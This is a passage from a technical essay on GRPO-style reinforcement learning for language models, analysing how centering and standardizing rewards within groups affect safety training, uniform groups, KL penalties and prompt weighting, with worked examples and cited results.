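Models trained this way made milder mistakes. Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models, and human reviewers rated 33% fewer responses as clearly unsafe from the new model than from the model trained to refuse. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the older o3, though those two models differ in many other ways. The new method also changed the supervised examples shown to the model before reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the graded reward alone. Yuan and colleagues don't explain in the method section how they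 computed the advantages, so the result isn't evidence about the effect of standardization.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead gives harm a meaningful zero. Annotators mark each response as safe or unsafe, then say which of two responses is more harmful, and a cost model learns from both. The comparisons set the differences in cost, as in Bradley-Terry, while the labels push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. In effect, each response is also compared with an imaginary one on the boundary of harm, whose cost is 0. Adding 50 to every cost on one prompt would preserve the differences but spoil the fit to the labels.

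This sets the zero point of the cost scale but not its unit, because annotators still never say whether the harm on one prompt is worse than on another. The two kinds of training data can also conflict. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that when both responses are harmless, the comparison still pushes up the cost of the less safe one, and it reports safe responses that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as unsafe.

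Graded safety rewards can still help when the grades distinguish only between responses to the same prompt. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained tool-using agents with GRPO on checklists covering tool choice, tool inputs, the final response and helpfulness. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this lowered the average risk score across four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%. Training with a reward of 1 or −1 from a safety classifier lowered it only to 26.0%. The checklists also covered more kinds of behaviour than the classifier did, so finer grading may not explain the whole difference.

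### Which pipelines have something to lose

| Reward | What its level means | Stakes across prompts | What dividing by the spread removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise reward model | Nothing fixed by the data | None | How consistently people would choose between the responses |
| Right-or-wrong checker | Share of correct answers | None, as every prompt is worth 1 | Nothing about stakes |
| Normalized rubric | Share of the checklist satisfied | None, as every prompt has the same maximum | How much of the checklist separates the responses |
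| Safe-completion reward | Helpfulness within the safety policy | Some, down to a floor | Differences in severity between prompts |
| Safe RLHF cost model | Which side of the harm boundary responses are on | None | How consistently people would call one response more harmful |
| Willingness to pay | Nothing fixed by the data | Yes, as far as the payments are accurate | The stakes |

For pairwise reward models, standardization removes information about how consistently people would prefer one response to another, not about the stakes. People would prefer the higher-reward response only 52.5% of the time if the two rewards differ by 0.1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. In a group of two, standardization produces the same advantages in both cases.

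Many pipelines mix several of these rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* used rules to check maths and code, a pairwise model for helpfulness, and a safety model trained on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labelled safe or unsafe. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, so different prompts had rewards in different units. There was no known way to compare a raw difference of 1 in helpfulness with a raw difference of 1 in safety. Standardization therefore replaced one arbitrary weighting with another, and lost no information about the relative stakes of prompts in the two sets.

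Standardization clearly loses information about stakes when someone has deliberately measured them in a unit that all prompts share, such as payments or graded severity. In other pipelines, removing the division by each prompt's standard deviation won't make training give more weight to dangerous prompts. With a pairwise reward model, training will instead give more weight to prompts where people agree on the better response, so a spelling fix will count as much as a medical error if people agree equally on both.

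## Does it matter that the absolute level of reward is lost?

Centering removes a group's absolute reward level whether or not the algorithm then divides by the spread, so Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 lose it as much as GRPO does. A policy can therefore get the same advantages whether its answers range from good to excellent or from harmful to lethal. For the usual training objective, a short proof shows that the level doesn't matter, and most objections concern what that proof leaves out.

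### Why the level drops out

Adding the same number c to every reward on one prompt doesn't change which policies are better. It doesn't change the expected gradient either:

E[ c · ∇ log π(y | x) ] = c · Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = c · Σ ∇π(y | x) = c · ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible responses. The second step holds because ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, and the third because the probabilities add up to 1. The number c can differ from prompt to prompt.

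The mean reward of the other responses in the group, a baseline called RLOO, is such a constant because the responses are independent samples. Bay and Yearick showed that using the whole group's mean instead only multiplies every advantage by (G − 1)/G, so the expected gradient shrinks by the same factor. With eight responses, the expected update is 12.5% smaller but has the same direction. *What Broke & Why* tells practitioners who switch to RLOO to expect a run that is "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

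This covers only centering. Division by the spread is a separate loss and the subject of the next section.

The proof assumes that the policy has no influence over which prompts it gets, as is the case when training on a fixed set of prompts. If every possible answer to a question about a terminal illness scores badly, the low reward is due to the question, and no policy could have avoided it.

### Groups whose rewards are all equal

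The proof is about the average update, but a training run takes a limited number of updates, each from a small sample. In many of those samples, all the rewards in a group are equal, so every advantage is zero and a group of eight harmful answers has the same effect as a group of eight safe ones.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained models on harmful requests with a reward that recorded only whether a response was safe. Half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe. If each response has probability p of being safe, a group contains both kinds with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. Some values:

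| Chance that a response is safe | 4 responses | 8 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

The proof already counts these zero-advantage groups in its average, so they don't contradict it. When 1% of responses are safe and each group has eight responses, about 92% of groups contribute nothing. In nearly all the rest, one safe response gets a centered advantage of +0.875 and seven unsafe ones get −0.125 each. Over enough groups, these contributions add up to the right total, but the estimate is noisy. If only 0.1% of responses are safe, the run may end before a useful group appears.

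Raw rewards wouldn't help much here. If the policy never produces a safe answer and every harmful one scores −10, its average reward is −10 however it divides probability among the harmful answers, so the true gradient is zero as well. An actual update with raw rewards would make the eight sampled answers less likely, but mostly by shifting probability to other harmful answers.

A uniform group can still affect the policy through terms that don't depend on the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 maths problems that a model got either always right or always wrong in 512 attempts. When training used only these problems, the KL penalty dominated the updates. Some developers also add an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output. Chen and colleagues show that when all reachable answers to a prompt are unsafe, this bonus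 spreads probability more evenly among them. In their runs, unsafe responses to difficult prompts stayed common and became more diverse.

Coarse graders make uniform groups more frequent. In *TSPO*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search for information over several turns and earn 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Throughout training, at least 40% of the five-response groups had only wrong final answers. In a later test, 62% of 41,621 failed attempts had retrieved the right answer but not used it. Ma and colleagues gave partial credit for the turns up to that retrieval, so near misses and total failures in the same group got different rewards. Average accuracy was higher than the strongest competing method's, by 13.6% in relative terms with a 7-billion-parameter model and 24% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Because partial credit recovered differences within groups,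 the method did not need the absolute level of reward.

### A safe answer in the same group

Suppose harmful answers to a drug question score −10 or −8, and declining to answer scores 0.

| Rewards | Centered | Standardized |
|---|---|---|
| −10, −10, −10, −10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| −10, −10, −10, −8 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +1.5 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| −10, −10, −8, 0 | −3, −3, −1, +7 | −0.73, −0.73, −0.24, +1.70 |

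In the second row, training reinforces a harmful answer because it is the least bad in its group. In the third, a single sampled refusal makes the same answer's advantage negative. The advantages can reflect how bad the harmful answers are in absolute terms only when the group also contains an acceptable response.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes a model's earlier safety training as a filter on what GRPO can explore, since GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that the model already produces for a given prompt. The paper contrasts this with an earlier experiment using KTO, which learns from responses marked as good or bad. That experiment sampled one response to each of 160 prompts and trained on the ten best and ten worst. This selection compares absolute scores across prompts, so training can discourage a terrible response even if no safe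 answer to the same prompt was sampled. But a rare harmful strategy that scores well can also be selected for training.

Chen and colleagues instead supply the missing answer by training the model to imitate a safe reference response to each harmful prompt, alongside the GRPO update. Adding this step to one version of their method raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%. Their full method, which also changes the rewards and the KL penalty, cut an 8-billion-parameter model's average safety error to 1.9%, compared with 15.5% for GRPO. This average combines harmful answers with needless refusals.

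Three other variants, designed to repair weak or missing advantages, scored between 16.1% and 16.5%, slightly worse than plain GRPO. One of them, *MDP-GRPO* (2026), adds fixed reference points to the group-relative advantage. This is some evidence that training on harmful prompts is limited by a lack of safe example answers, not by the loss of the absolute reward level.

### Should a failed response ever gain?

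In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to the case in the second row of the table. They argue that a response that objectively fails should never get a positive advantage, however bad the other responses to the same prompt are. In one batch from early in a GRPO run, 18% of the responses were failures with positive advantages.

Their remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below a threshold for correctness:

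A_i = r_i − max(threshold, mean)

While the group mean is below the threshold, every failure gets a negative advantage. Once the mean rises above it, the formula becomes ordinary centering, and correct responses that score below the mean get negative advantages too.

The derivation above refutes the principle. If the group mean is always below the threshold, CoRPO's baseline is constant, so it doesn't affect the expected gradient. CoRPO and centering then push the policy in the same direction on average, even though they give the failed response advantages of opposite sign. When the mean can fall on either side of the threshold, the baseline depends slightly on the response's own reward. But with eight responses, an extra point of reward still raises a response's expected advantage by between 0.875 and 1, so the two methods optimize nearly the same objective.

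A response can become more likely even if its advantage is always negative. Suppose a policy gives −10 answers with probability 60%, a −8 answer with probability 30% and a refusal worth 0 with probability 10%, so its average reward is −8.4. If the policy has one adjustable score per response, the expected change in each score is proportional to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, whatever constant baseline we use. The −8 answer is 0.4 above average, so it becomes more likely even if its advantage is −8 every time it appears. This happens because the −10 answers appear more often and are pushed down more, and the probability they lose goes to the other responses.

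However, the refusal gains probability faster. If the harmful answers stay in their two-to-one proportion, the average reward exceeds −8 once the refusal's probability passes about 14%, and the −8 answer then starts to lose probability. Training can therefore reinforce the least bad response for a while and still reach the best one, provided that the policy samples the best one at all.

Garg and colleagues have a better point about unreliable graders. If a model grader's scores among failures are mostly noise, there is no reason to prefer a −1 failure to a −2 failure. But a fixed baseline doesn't remove that preference from the average update, whereas giving every failure the same reward would.

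Their experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge which of two solutions was correct, with rewards of 1, 0.5, −1 and −2 and a threshold of 0. These are the average accuracies over 16 attempts:

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Maths | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

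Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO generalizes better. On the subject it wasn't trained on, CoRPO gains 1.5 points in one case and 0.2 in the other, but in both cases it loses about 1.5 points on the subject it was trained on. I would not put much weight on differences this small without repeated runs.

Two methods with the same expected gradient can still learn different policies. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed for simpler learning problems that the curvature of the objective and the noise in the gradient don't fully explain how a baseline affects learning. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) found that in a related method, natural policy gradient, a baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive. Early in CoRPO's training, negative advantages contributed about three times as much to the loss as positive ones,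 while under GRPO the two were balanced, and we can't determine from the derivation which is better.

### Putting the level back

The largest reported effect comes from Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*. They gave every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of how the rest of the group scored. This "Sign" advantage, 2r − 1, is twice the difference between the reward r and a fixed baseline of one half. They compared it with a method they call DrGRPO, which, unlike the original Dr. GRPO, divides by the group's spread.

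A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 25.5% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, before training. After training with groups of four, it scored 73.8% under Sign and 28.4% under the standardized method, each averaged over seven runs. The worst Sign run beat the best standardized run by 34 points.

The proposed explanation is uniform groups, in which the answers are all right or all wrong. In one standardized run, 55% of the groups were all wrong and 14.5% were all right. If every problem had the same 25% success rate, only 32% of groups would have been uniform. Real problems vary in difficulty, and those that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails produce far more uniform groups than the average success rate suggests. The log covers four groups per training step, so on average only about 1.2 of them had any effect.

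Nie and colleagues also prove that pushing down every response in an all-wrong group raises the chance of a right answer on average. This fits the derivation, since lowering the total probability of wrong answers must raise the total probability of right ones. But the size of the effect depends on how much a change in the parameters alters the chance of a right answer, and it alters it very little when the model almost never succeeds. A 2-billion-parameter model stayed at 17.4% after training with Sign.

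With groups of eight, the standardized method reached 81.7% and Sign reached 85.8%, so the gap shrank from 45 points to 4. On MATH-500, a harder benchmark, the standardized method did better than Sign, scoring 32.3% to Sign's 29.3% over three runs each.

The 45-point gap probably overstates how much mathematics the standardized runs failed to learn. In a separate test on 200 GSM8K questions, with randomly sampled answers of up to 512 tokens, the untrained model already got 81.4% right on a single attempt. The standardized model got 85.3% and the Sign model 93.2%, a gap of about 8 points. The untrained model scored 25.5% on the other version of the test, where it may have lost most of its marks for length or format. Sign still fixed the problem much faster, whatever it was, which is useful.

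He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that 28–45% of groups were uniform under GRPO across six Qwen2.5 models. Over 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, the share of uniform groups in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. Uniform groups may not have caused the poor results, because small models and badly matched problems could produce both.

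Their more informative intervention adds invented rewards to uniform groups, when there are too many of them, before computing the mean and spread. With eight wrong answers worth 0 and one invented reward of 0.1, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.35. With eight right answers worth 1 and one invented reward of 0.5, each right answer gets +0.35. This restores the distinction between all-wrong and all-right groups that centering removed. On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model scored 58.6% with GRPO, 63.2% with invented rewards for all-wrong groups only, 60.8% for all-right groups only, and 67.2% with both.

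These runs warrant caution, though, because five of the six models scored lower on GSM8K than before any reinforcement learning, even with the new method. The 7-billion-parameter maths model fell from 86.3% to 65.3% under GRPO and to 69.7% with invented rewards.

### Throwing uniform groups away

*DAPO* (2025) takes the opposite approach, discarding every group whose responses are all correct or all wrong and sampling new prompts until the batch is full. Without this filter, more groups become entirely correct as training proceeds, so fewer contribute to the gradient, which becomes smaller and noisier. In DAPO's experiments, each batch contained 512 prompts with 16 responses each. Adding the filter as the last of several changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%.

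The filter does not change the expected direction of the update. Discarded groups would have contributed zero, so removing them only increases the average over groups. If 40% of groups are uniform, the average over the rest is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as large as the average over all groups. DAPO has no KL penalty, so the discarded groups would not have affected the update through that term either.

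*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter concentrates training on problems of middling difficulty, because hard prompts rarely produce a mixed group. That is true, but uniform groups from those prompts have no effect in an unfiltered batch either. *Reinforce-Ada* instead draws more samples for hard prompts, which raises the chance of finding a success.

Evidence on the filter's value is mixed. He and colleagues found that it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 65.0% to 68.3% but required 1.8 times as much sampling. Dropping uniform groups without replacing them gave 67.1%. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that the filter held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75. Its explanation is that filtering can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave the inferior ones, but DAPO's published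 rule keeps or discards whole groups.

In safety training, the discarded all-wrong groups are those in which every sampled answer was harmful. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a safety-training method, omits prompts that a model completely fails, calling them "mathematically redundant". A single all-harmful group is redundant in this sense, but the same prompt can still produce useful groups. If 5% of a model's answers to a prompt are safe, 66% of its eight-response groups will be entirely unsafe, but the model would learn from the other 34%. A developer who removes the prompt for good after one all-harmful group loses those useful groups as well.

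### Situations that the policy brings about

The proof fails when earlier actions determine which situations arise later. Suppose an agent can back up a database before changing it. If it does, its options at the next step receive rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If it doesn't and the change goes wrong, they receive −100, −99 and −98. Centering the rewards within each situation gives −1, 0 and +1 in both cases. The agent learns to choose the best remaining option after losing the database, but it doesn't learn to avoid the loss, because the only reason to make a backup is the difference between the two reward levels, which centering removes.

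Whether training loses this information depends on what the program groups together. If it adds up the rewards in each episode and compares episodes that start from the same prompt, the episodes with a lost database score about 100 points lower, and centering keeps that difference. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics chips over several turns, compares attempts turn by turn but also keeps the difference, because it credits each turn with all the rewards that follow. Training loses the information when the program compares only actions taken in the same situation and credits each with only its immediate reward.

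### Goals with a fixed line

Some goals depend on the absolute level of reward, such as keeping every reward at or above zero. Rewards of −3, −1, 1 and 3 include two violations of that goal, while rewards of 7, 9, 11 and 13 include none, but centering turns both groups into −3, −1, 1 and 3.

Keeping the raw rewards wouldn't be enough to stop a policy's rewards from falling below zero. A policy that gets 10 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise averages 7, so training on raw rewards prefers it to one that always gets 1. Average raw reward is the wrong objective for this goal, whether or not a baseline is subtracted. A developer can instead replace each reward with 1 if it is at least zero and 0 if it is not, so that the average measures how often the policy meets the goal. Centering these new rewards doesn't change the expected direction of training, but the developer has to replace the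 rewards before centering them, because the centered rewards no longer show where zero was.

To enforce a limit on the overall rate of harm, such as one harmful response in 1,000, the program has to count violations across prompts. It can't get that count from centered rewards, so methods with hard safety terms have to track it separately.

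## What happens when some prompts matter more than others?

Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards hardly affects the result in some training runs, but in others it leads the policy to learn the opposite of the behavior that gets more reward.

### A weight of one over the spread

Dividing a group's advantages by the spread gives the prompt a weight of one over the spread when a training step adds up the contributions of all prompts:

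centered update = Σ g(x)

standardized update = Σ g(x) / s(x)

Here g(x) is the centered contribution of prompt x, and s(x) is the spread of its group. If a question about a drug dose has a spread of 5 and a question about commas has a spread of 0.05, dividing by the spread gives them weights of 0.2 and 20. This increases the comma question's weight by a factor of 100 relative to the dose question's.

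The standard deviation of a prompt's rewards can be small because different answers earn similar rewards, or because the policy nearly always gives the same answer. Dividing by it gives the prompt the same large weight in both cases, which also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the squared error of a prompt's standardized gradient that is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound if the noise stays the same.

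When eight responses to a prompt are about equally good, much of the spread in their scores may be grader noise, and standardization scales it up to the same spread as on any other prompt. Model graders can be noisy enough for this to matter. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model score eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, scoring each response 16 times. The median agreement between the repeated rankings was 0.61, where 1 means they always agree.

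The spread comes from the same sample as the gradient, so dividing by it could change the direction of a prompt's expected update as well as its size. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *GradAlign* that with rewards of 0 and 1, it changes only the size. They also show that this does not hold for rewards in general.

For example, suppose a policy gives answers worth 10, 1 and 0 with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, so its average reward is 2.5. In groups of two, centering gives the answer worth 1 an average advantage of −0.75. Standardization gives it +1 when the other answer is worth 0 and −1 when the other is worth 10, for an average of +0.1. In larger groups, the sample standard deviation varies less, so the expected update approaches the centered update divided by a constant.

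### When the weights don't matter

If we could set the policy separately for every prompt and train until nothing improved, the policy would always give the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by 100 wouldn't change which response that is. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, make this point for right-or-wrong rewards. They compare the choice between GRPO and simpler methods to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which lead to the same answer when a perfect classifier exists.

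The argument fails if prompts compete for the same parameters, if training stops early, or if a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. At least two of these apply to nearly every language model.

### Two prompts and one parameter

Suppose a safe answer to the dose question scores 0 and a dangerous one scores −10, while a right answer to the comma question scores 0.1 and a wrong one scores 0. A single parameter θ controls both answers. The policy gives a safe dose answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and a right comma answer with probability 1 − p, so it can only improve on one question by getting worse on the other.

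As θ rises, p increases at a rate of p(1 − p), so the expected dose reward rises at a rate of 10p(1 − p) and the expected comma reward falls at a rate of 0.1p(1 − p). Dividing each rate by its spread, 10√(p(1 − p)) for dose and 0.1√(p(1 − p)) for comma, leaves √(p(1 − p)) for the dose question and −√(p(1 − p)) for the comma question.

With large groups and p at 50%, the updates to θ are:

| Training set and method | From dose questions | From comma questions | Total |
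|---|---|---|---|
| One of each, centered | +2.5 | −0.025 | +2.475 |
| One of each, standardized | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| One dose, two comma, centered | +2.5 | −0.05 | +2.45 |
| One dose, two comma, standardized | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Centered training raises θ until nearly every dose answer is safe. With one question of each kind, the standardized updates cancel at every value of p, so on average the share of dangerous answers doesn't change. With a second comma question, standardized training pushes the share of safe dose answers towards zero. The policy then gets a reward of 0.2 on commas and −10 on the dose. The centered updates would balance only with 100 comma questions per dose question, because a dose error lowers the reward 100 times as much as a comma error.

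A model with billions of parameters can often learn both tasks, so conflicts this stark should be uncommon. But the weights still affect the order in which it learns them. Suppose each question has its own parameter, both start at 50%, and the learning rate is 0.01:

| Steps and method | Safe dose answers | Right comma answers |
|---|---|---|
| 200, centered | 94% | 51% |
| 200, standardized | 72% | 72% |
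| 2,000, centered | 99.5% | 62% |
| 2,000, standardized | 99.0% | 99.0% |

If training stops after 200 steps, 28% of the standardized policy's dose answers are still dangerous, compared with 6% for the centered policy. After 2,000 steps, both policies' dose answers are nearly all safe, and the standardized policy is much better at commas. A higher learning rate would speed up both methods but would not change which question the centered policy learns first.

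The Adam optimizer, which most language model training uses, rescales the updates to each parameter separately, so it would remove much of the difference in the second example. It can't correct the first example, because both questions act on the same parameter and their contributions cancel before Adam rescales the update.

### What standardized training maximizes

If a prompt's rewards take only two values, we can write down the objective that standardized training follows. Let p be the chance of the better response and d the gap between the two rewards. The gradient of the average reward is d∇p and the spread is d√(p(1 − p)), so dividing gives

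∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

Davis and Recht derive this for rewards of 0 and 1, assuming very large groups. Centered training maximizes the average of d·p over prompts, whereas standardized training maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p. The second formula doesn't contain d, so the dose question and the comma question have the same objective under standardized training.

The arcsine gives more weight to improvements in success rates near 0% and 100%. Raising a success rate from 99% to 100% counts ten times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. This is the difficulty bias that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* objects to. The bias could be useful for a grader that returns only safe or unsafe, because it puts extra weight on removing the last few unsafe answers.

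The effect is much weaker with small groups. When failures are very rare, a group of G responses hardly ever contains more than one. The expected standardized update is then √(G − 1) times the gradient of the success rate, which is the maximum weight. With eight responses, this maximum is 2.65, compared with a weight of 1.86 for a prompt that the policy gets right half the time. A percentage point of success rate near 0% or 100% therefore counts at most 1.4 times as much as one near 50%.

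Bay and Yearick measured the shift on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with known success rates for one model. In the limit of large groups, the problems that model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time supply 13.9% of the total gradient with centering and 24.7% with standardization. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

The simulation had 6,000 prompts, each with its own parameter, so no prompt could interfere with another. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest averaged a 99% success rate with standardization and 88% with centering. Both methods have the same optimum, but *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes that the arcsine objective may lead the policy there by a different path. If every correct answer is worth the same, a mild shift towards hard problems may do little harm, which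 could be why Mistral found no significant difference when it compared divisors for Magistral. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues in favor of dividing by the standard deviation because it adapts the step size to each prompt.

### Three or more reward values

When rewards can take three or more values, standardized training generally doesn't follow any fixed objective. A fixed objective gives each policy a value, so the total gain from moving between two policies can't depend on the route, but under standardized training it generally does.

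If the possible answers to a prompt score 1, 2 and 3, the total gain implied by standardized updates depends on the route the policy takes from the worst answer to the best. When the policy moves gradually from always giving the worst answer to always giving the middle one, every group along the way contains at most two different rewards. Standardization removes the size of the gap between them, so the implied gains add up to a positive number c that depends only on the group size. Moving from the middle answer to the best adds another c, for a total of 2c. But if the policy moves directly from the worst answer to the best, each group again contains at most two different rewards, so the total is only c. An objective would give the same total for both routes, so the standardized updates cannot correspond to any objective.

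With centering, the gains are in proportion to the reward gaps of 1, 1 and 2, and the two routes agree.

Patel and colleagues prove the result for groups of two by calculating the curl of the updates, which would be zero if the updates were the gradient of an objective. For rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the curl is −2. They find that the average violation shrinks as groups get larger but doesn't disappear.

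Per-prompt standardization doesn't necessarily stop a policy from finding the best answer to a single prompt, because the highest-scoring response in a group never has a negative advantage. When prompts conflict, however, no general formula describes the trade-off the policy makes, and a developer can't check in advance whether it is acceptable.

### The KL penalty

Stakes can matter even for a single prompt if training includes a KL penalty. GRPO adds the penalty separately, so dividing the rewards by the spread leaves the penalty at full size. Vojnovic and Yun work out which policy the training settles on. With large groups, every response that the policy still gives satisfies

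π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model, β is the weight of the penalty, and A(y) is the response's standardized advantage under the final policy. Since A(y)/β equals (r(y) − mean)/(β · spread), standardized training acts like centered training with a penalty weight of β times the spread.

Suppose β is 0.04, the default in Hugging Face's TRL library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote their paper. When the policy in our example is evenly split, the penalty's effective weight is 0.2 on the dose question and 0.002 on the comma question, so it constrains the policy most where the rewards differ most.

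If there are only two possible answers, the size of the reward gap has no effect on the final policy. Vojnovic and Yun prove that with large groups, the better answer has a final probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), or 99.8% for β = 0.04, as long as the reference model gives it a nonzero probability. For groups of two, the lower bound is 1 − β, or 96%, if the grader always gives the same answer the same score.

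Without the division, small gaps have small effects. These are the final probabilities of the better answer if the reference model gives each answer 50%, calculated with large groups and the same penalty:

| Reward gap | Centered | Standardized |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.96% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 99.96% |
| 0.01 | 56% | 99.96% |

With centering, the penalty stops the policy from changing much for a trivial gain in reward. This helps if small reward differences are mostly grader error. Standardization removes this protection, so the policy moves almost all the way to the better-scoring answer even if the gap is 0.01.

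Vojnovic and Yun also found that, near the final policy, the gradient of GRPO's penalty matches that of the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the policy and the reference model in the usual KL penalty. Removing the division restores the reward term of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, and also correcting the penalty gives the usual result, in which π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β). The analysis leaves out clipping, which limits the size of each policy change in GRPO, and doesn't apply to recipes such as DAPO that have no KL penalty.

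### Collisions in simulated driving

The most direct test of whether standardization makes a policy neglect high-stakes situations comes from self-driving cars. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a planner with about 5 million parameters on nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from over 1,300 hours of recorded driving in four cities. The planner works like a small language model whose tokens each represent half a second of movement. They first trained it to imitate human drivers, then used GRPO to train it on 100,000 scenarios, with a group of four planned routes for each.

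The reward is zero whenever the car collides or leaves the drivable area. Otherwise it is a weighted sum of scores for time to collision, comfort, speed limits and progress along the route. After the imitation stage, nearly 80% of groups contained no safety violation, so the rewards within each of those groups differed only because of these secondary goals.

Suppose a safe group of drives has rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, where the 0.8 is for a slightly uncomfortable drive. Another group has 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, where the 0 is for a crash. The groups' standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.39, but standardization gives the uncomfortable drive and the crash the same advantage, −1.73. Tang and colleagues prove that groups with violations have the larger standard deviation under conditions they report for their planner, so GRPO gives those groups less weight. When they plotted the sizes of the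 advantages, the safe and unsafe groups overlapped almost completely at the low end, and some of the largest advantages came from safe groups.

Their alternative subtracts the mean and divides by a fixed constant, 0.1. These are the test scores out of 100, where higher is better:

| Score | Imitation only | Standardized | Fixed divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 94.83 | 93.87 | 97.32 |
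| Time to collision | 90.04 | 91.57 | 95.02 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 94.64 | 96.93 | 97.32 |
| Speed limits | 96.57 | 99.65 | 99.45 |
| Comfort | 99.62 | 99.62 | 99.62 |
| Progress | 91.64 | 94.11 | 91.94 |
| Overall, other cars replay recorded routes | 85.61 | 88.65 | 91.23 |
| Overall, other cars react | 82.81 | 88.35 | 90.04 |

Standardized training made the car faster along its route and slightly worse at avoiding collisions, though its scores for time to collision and staying in the drivable area both rose. The fixed divisor eliminated most of the extra progress but improved collision avoidance.

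Tang and colleagues also report that the fixed divisor reduced the share of groups with a safety violation from 6.7% to 4.7%. They don't make clear whether the 6.7% comes from standardized training or from an earlier point in the same run. Standardized training seems more likely, because about 20% of groups were unsafe before either kind of training began.

The differences in collision scores come from a small number of scenarios. Most of the scores in the table are multiples of about 0.38 points, which fits a test of 261 scenarios. If so, the drop from 94.83 to 93.87 amounts to two and a half scenarios and could easily be chance. The gap between standardized training and the fixed divisor amounts to nine scenarios, which is harder to dismiss as chance. But the comparison gives one score per method, with no error bars or mention of repeated runs, and all of the driving was simulated.

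The fixed divisor also changes the balance between the rewards and the KL penalty. In the unsafe group above, it makes the advantages almost four times as large as standardization does, while the penalty stays the same. Tang and colleagues found that performance was stable for constants from 0.0001 to 0.1, so the overall size of the advantages probably doesn't explain the improvement. A comparison with standardized training at several penalty weights would have been stronger evidence.

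The experiment also can't measure degrees of harm, because a scraped bumper and a fatal crash both receive zero reward. It is evidence that standardization can give too little weight to collisions compared with comfort and progress.

### Tiny differences among wrong answers

Standardization can also ruin training on tasks that involve no danger. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained models on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. But if every answer in a group is wrong, the shortest one scores best, and standardization turns the small differences in penalty into advantages of normal size, which Yu calls phantom advantages.

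For instance, if the rewards in an all-wrong group range from −0.30 to −0.05, their standard deviation is about 0.09. The standardized advantages then reach about ±1.4, as large as in a group with both right and wrong answers. Centering alone gives advantages of about ±0.12, compared with ±0.7 in a mixed group, so the mixed group has roughly six times the influence.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved about 71.5% of GSM8K problems before training. After 40 steps of standardized training, it averaged 8.0% over four runs, and its answers had typically shrunk to a few tokens. Yu also tested two filters that cancel the advantages in some groups. One applies to groups whose full rewards, including the length penalty, are all equal, and the other to groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. The table gives the final accuracy:

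| Model, test and filter | Standardized | Centered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K, no filter | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K, filter on full reward | 4.0% | 74.7% |
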